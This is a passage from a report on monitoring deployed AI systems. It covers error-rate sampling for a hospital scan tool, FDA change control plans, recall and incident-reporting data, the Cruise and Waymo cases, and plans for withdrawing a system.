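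n = [1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96)]² / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 390

The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent. In 390 cases, the hospital would expect about 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and it would raise the alarm at 13 errors. At 50 reviews a week, reviewing the 390 cases takes nearly eight weeks.

That calculation assumes the hospital checks the results only once, at the end. A hospital that tests for a change every week will get many more false alarms. It can instead keep a running tally, which statisticians call a cusum. Each error adds 34 points, each correct output subtracts one, and the tally never goes below zero. If the alarm is set at 150 points, the hospital will detect a doubling of the error rate after about six weeks on average, and will get a false alarm roughly every year and a half.

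The severity of the errors should determine how many cases the hospital reviews. Suppose the tool handles 400 scans a week, one error in ten does serious harm, and the reviews come too late to help the patients concerned:

| Reviews per week | Weeks to notice | Extra errors by then | Extra patients seriously harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.8 | 62 | 6 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 31 | 3 |
| 200 | 2 | 16 | 1 or 2 |
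| 400 | 1 | 8 | About 1 |

The hospital should start from the last column and decide how much harm it could accept before the alarm goes off. For software that writes appointment letters, 50 reviews would be plenty.

Random sampling is nearly useless for detecting rare errors. Detecting a rise from one error in 1,000 cases to two in 1,000 takes about 8,000 reviews, or three years at 50 a week. For errors that could kill, the hospital should also review every case in which the tool and the radiologist disagreed, and every patient who came back within a week. The hospital can't estimate an error rate from these cases, but reviewing them reveals dangerous errors much sooner. It should investigate after even a single death, whatever the statistics show.

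### Which changes need new evidence

In the United States, a provider can agree future updates with the FDA in a predetermined change control plan (FDA guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the provider can make those changes without a new application. According to Covington, the first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

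For the bleed tool, changes might sort like this:

| Change | Whose approval it needs | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider corrects a spelling mistake on the screen | Nobody's outside the company | File the notice |
| It retrains the model on more scans, as the plan describes | The FDA's, which it gave with the plan | Compare both versions on recent scans |
| It adds a scanner brand that the plan leaves out | Probably a new FDA decision | Test the tool on scans from that brand |
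| It offers the tool for children | A new FDA decision | Repeat its own approval from the start |
| The hospital lets unflagged scans wait until morning | The hospital's own | Redo the hazard analysis and safety case |

A product can get steadily worse even if every update follows the plan. Suppose the plan allows each new version to detect up to one percentage point fewer bleeds than the one before. After five updates, a tool that missed 5.5 per cent of bleeds could be missing 10.5 per cent. The provider should compare each update with both the version it replaces and the version the FDA first authorised.

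Sometimes neither the provider nor the hospital chooses the update. The generative feature that drafts radiology reports may run on another company's language model, which that company can replace at any time. The FDA has asked which contracts and technical controls would help. It is also considering voluntary, confidential files in which model developers could describe their models and promise notice of updates, but Innolitics quotes the FDA's concern that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

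A hospital can protect itself in the meantime:

1. The contract fixes the model version and requires 90 days' notice before the supplier retires it.
2. Every night, the feature processes 400 stored cases with known answers. Innolitics suggested nightly tests to the FDA in 2024 as a way to catch unannounced changes. A doubled error rate could show up the next morning instead of after eight weeks. Stored cases can't reveal a change in the hospital's patients, so the weekly reviews continue.
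3. If the results shift without notice, the hospital switches the feature off and radiologists write their own reports.
4. The feature returns only after the hospital has tested the new model with its own staff.

If the supplier retires the old model and the new one fails these tests, the hospital has to do without the feature.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about generative AI devices before sale if companies monitor them more closely afterwards. A company might repeat the benchmark exam periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift. The FDA is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO. According to MedTech Dive, companies in the pilot can collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation, and one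 of them offers phone therapy through an AI voice agent.

Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions, strongly favours requiring less study before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of a system and one group of patients, months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted.

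Lenz is more sceptical. The FDA has suggested that later data could fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice. The FDA may also need new legal powers, because current rules require a company to verify a device again when it changes the design, but a generative device's performance can drift without any distinct change.

The quality of the monitoring is also in doubt. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the FDA's interest but told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are too loose. She thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working, but in her experience this is "not always happening". CTA, a trade group for technology companies, acknowledges that few established protocols cover who should monitor generative AI in healthcare, or how. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) asked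 the FDA for risk-based standards that would apply to vendors after deployment.

Leaving evidence until after sale makes sense for things that only real use can reveal, such as how attentive staff are after six months. It makes much less sense for an error rate that the company could have measured earlier. Finding out whether a device is wrong 2 or 4 per cent of the time means reviewing about 390 cases, before or after sale. In a shadow deployment, no patient's care depends on the device's outputs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to give examples of when shadow deployment provides enough evidence, which would help both companies and the FDA.

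### What recalls and adverse-event reports catch

AI medical devices look fairly safe in the reported data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices that the FDA cleared up to July 2023. It found adverse-event reports for 5.2 per cent of them and recalls for 5.8 per cent, both lower rates than for other devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

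However, a low number of reports may also mean that people aren't reporting problems. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* finds the FDA's adverse-event database inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices. The database works best for obvious failures, such as a pump that stops. If the bleed-detection tool and the radiologist miss the same bleed, the hospital sees a misdiagnosis and may not suspect the software. A report about one patient also can't show that an error rate has doubled.

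Recalls give some reason to keep asking for evidence before sale. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 devices, a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. Only 13 of the 43 had a reported clinical performance study, compared with just over half of all 903. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counted 182 recall events for 60 devices. About 43 per cent of these events occurred within a year of clearance.

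*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also found that missing information on clinical studies was among the factors most strongly associated with recall. This doesn't prove that studies prevent recalls, since careful companies may both run more studies and build better products. But it is a poor reason to ask companies for even less evidence. The same study found that few AI devices were formally withdrawn from the market. A recall often means a software update, so a hospital may need to decide for itself whether to stop using a device.

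### Who has to report an incident

| System | What people report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation's confidential reports | Anything that staff consider unsafe, including near misses | 10 days, to qualify for protection from penalties | NASA, which removes the names |
| US crash reports for automated vehicles, 2025 version | Crashes above set thresholds | 5 days for the most serious, monthly for others | NHTSA |
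| EU AI Act | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law | Usually 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of infrastructure | The national authority |

The EU duties will have practical effect once the high-risk rules apply, in 2027 and 2028. Providers of AI medical devices will instead report injuries under medical device law.

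Of the three, only the aviation system routinely collects near misses, and it gives people a good reason to report their own mistakes. Independent investigators also examine serious accidents. The NTSB cannot fine anyone, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less to fear from talking. A hospital can copy the idea cheaply by sending reports about its AI tools to someone outside the department that uses them.

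Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, shows what can happen when a regulator depends on a company's account. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met California's DMV the next day. According to the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, staff tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and nobody mentioned the dragging, though more than 100 employees already knew of it. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped all driverless service two days later. In 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report,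 and General Motors stopped funding the taxis. A regulator can reduce the risk of missing such facts by requiring the complete recording within a day or two and watching it without the company.

The crash also shows that a stop procedure needs testing as much as the driving does. Pulling over is normally the safe choice, but here it caused much of the harm.

### A fix is a new version

In a more recent example, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Crash reports would have missed the problem. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its robotaxis*. The first federal investigation followed a video from Atlanta.

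Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked in 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

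Neither figure shows whether the fix made the cars safer. The fleet grew quickly afterwards and encountered more school buses, so the number of incidents could rise even if each car had become safer. Citations depend on somebody seeing the car, and schools were closed for part of the time since March. A better measure would be illegal passes per 1,000 stopped buses before and after the fix, which Waymo should be able to calculate from its recordings. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a mistake would show, with about 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,000.

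Waymo's recalls over freeway construction zones followed a similar course. The June 2026 recall over closed roads was the company's fourth in 28 months, according to WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026). In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company issued another recall that day for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

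Cars that run the same software have the same software faults, and a company can send a fix to all of them within days. That speed is valuable, but it also lets the company install an inadequate fix across the fleet before anyone has tested it properly. The company should install the fix on part of the fleet first and keep any restriction, such as a ban on freeways, until there is evidence that the new version itself is safe.

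### A plan for withdrawal

The authority plan lets a radiologist stop the bleed tool for a night. A withdrawal can last for months, so it needs a budget and a rota as well. These are examples of what three deployers might decide in advance:

| | Hospital's bleed tool | Bank's payment model | Driverless shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 13 errors in 390 reviewed scans, a death to which the tool contributed, or an unannounced new version | Catch rate below the pass mark, or fraud losses above a weekly limit | Entry into a closed road, or a crash that a careful driver would have avoided |
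| Who decides | The clinical safety officer suspends it, and the medical director decides whether it returns | The senior manager responsible for payments, or a named deputy | The fleet company's safety manager, or the authority that issued the permit |
| Fallback | Radiologists read scans in order of arrival, with a second one on duty at night | Fixed rules choose which payments to hold | Buses with drivers |
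| Staff who can do it | Every radiologist works one shift in five without the tool | Some analysts review payments each week without seeing the model's score | Licensed drivers drive the route every month |

People can't always take over when a system is withdrawn. Checking a million payments a day at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours of work daily. The bank's 130 analysts can check about 1 per cent of the payments, so the bank needs simple rules to choose them, such as large first payments to a new recipient. It should test those rules on last month's payments while the model is still working, because the rules will probably catch less fraud than the model and hold up more honest customers.

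The hospital also has to recheck scans from before the alarm. If the tool had been getting worse for eight weeks by then, it processed about 3,200 scans in that time. Rereading them at five minutes each would take about 270 hours. The hospital should start with the kind of patient in whom it found the errors, and tell anyone whose diagnosis changes.

The hospital should rehearse withdrawing the tool every few months by switching it off for a full day and night, with extra radiologists on call. This gives staff some of the unaided practice they need, and the hospital can measure how long patients wait and how many bleeds the radiologists miss. If scans pile up by midnight, the hospital can no longer do without the tool. It then has to hire more staff or pay for outside cover before it can honestly list manual reading as a fallback in its safety case.
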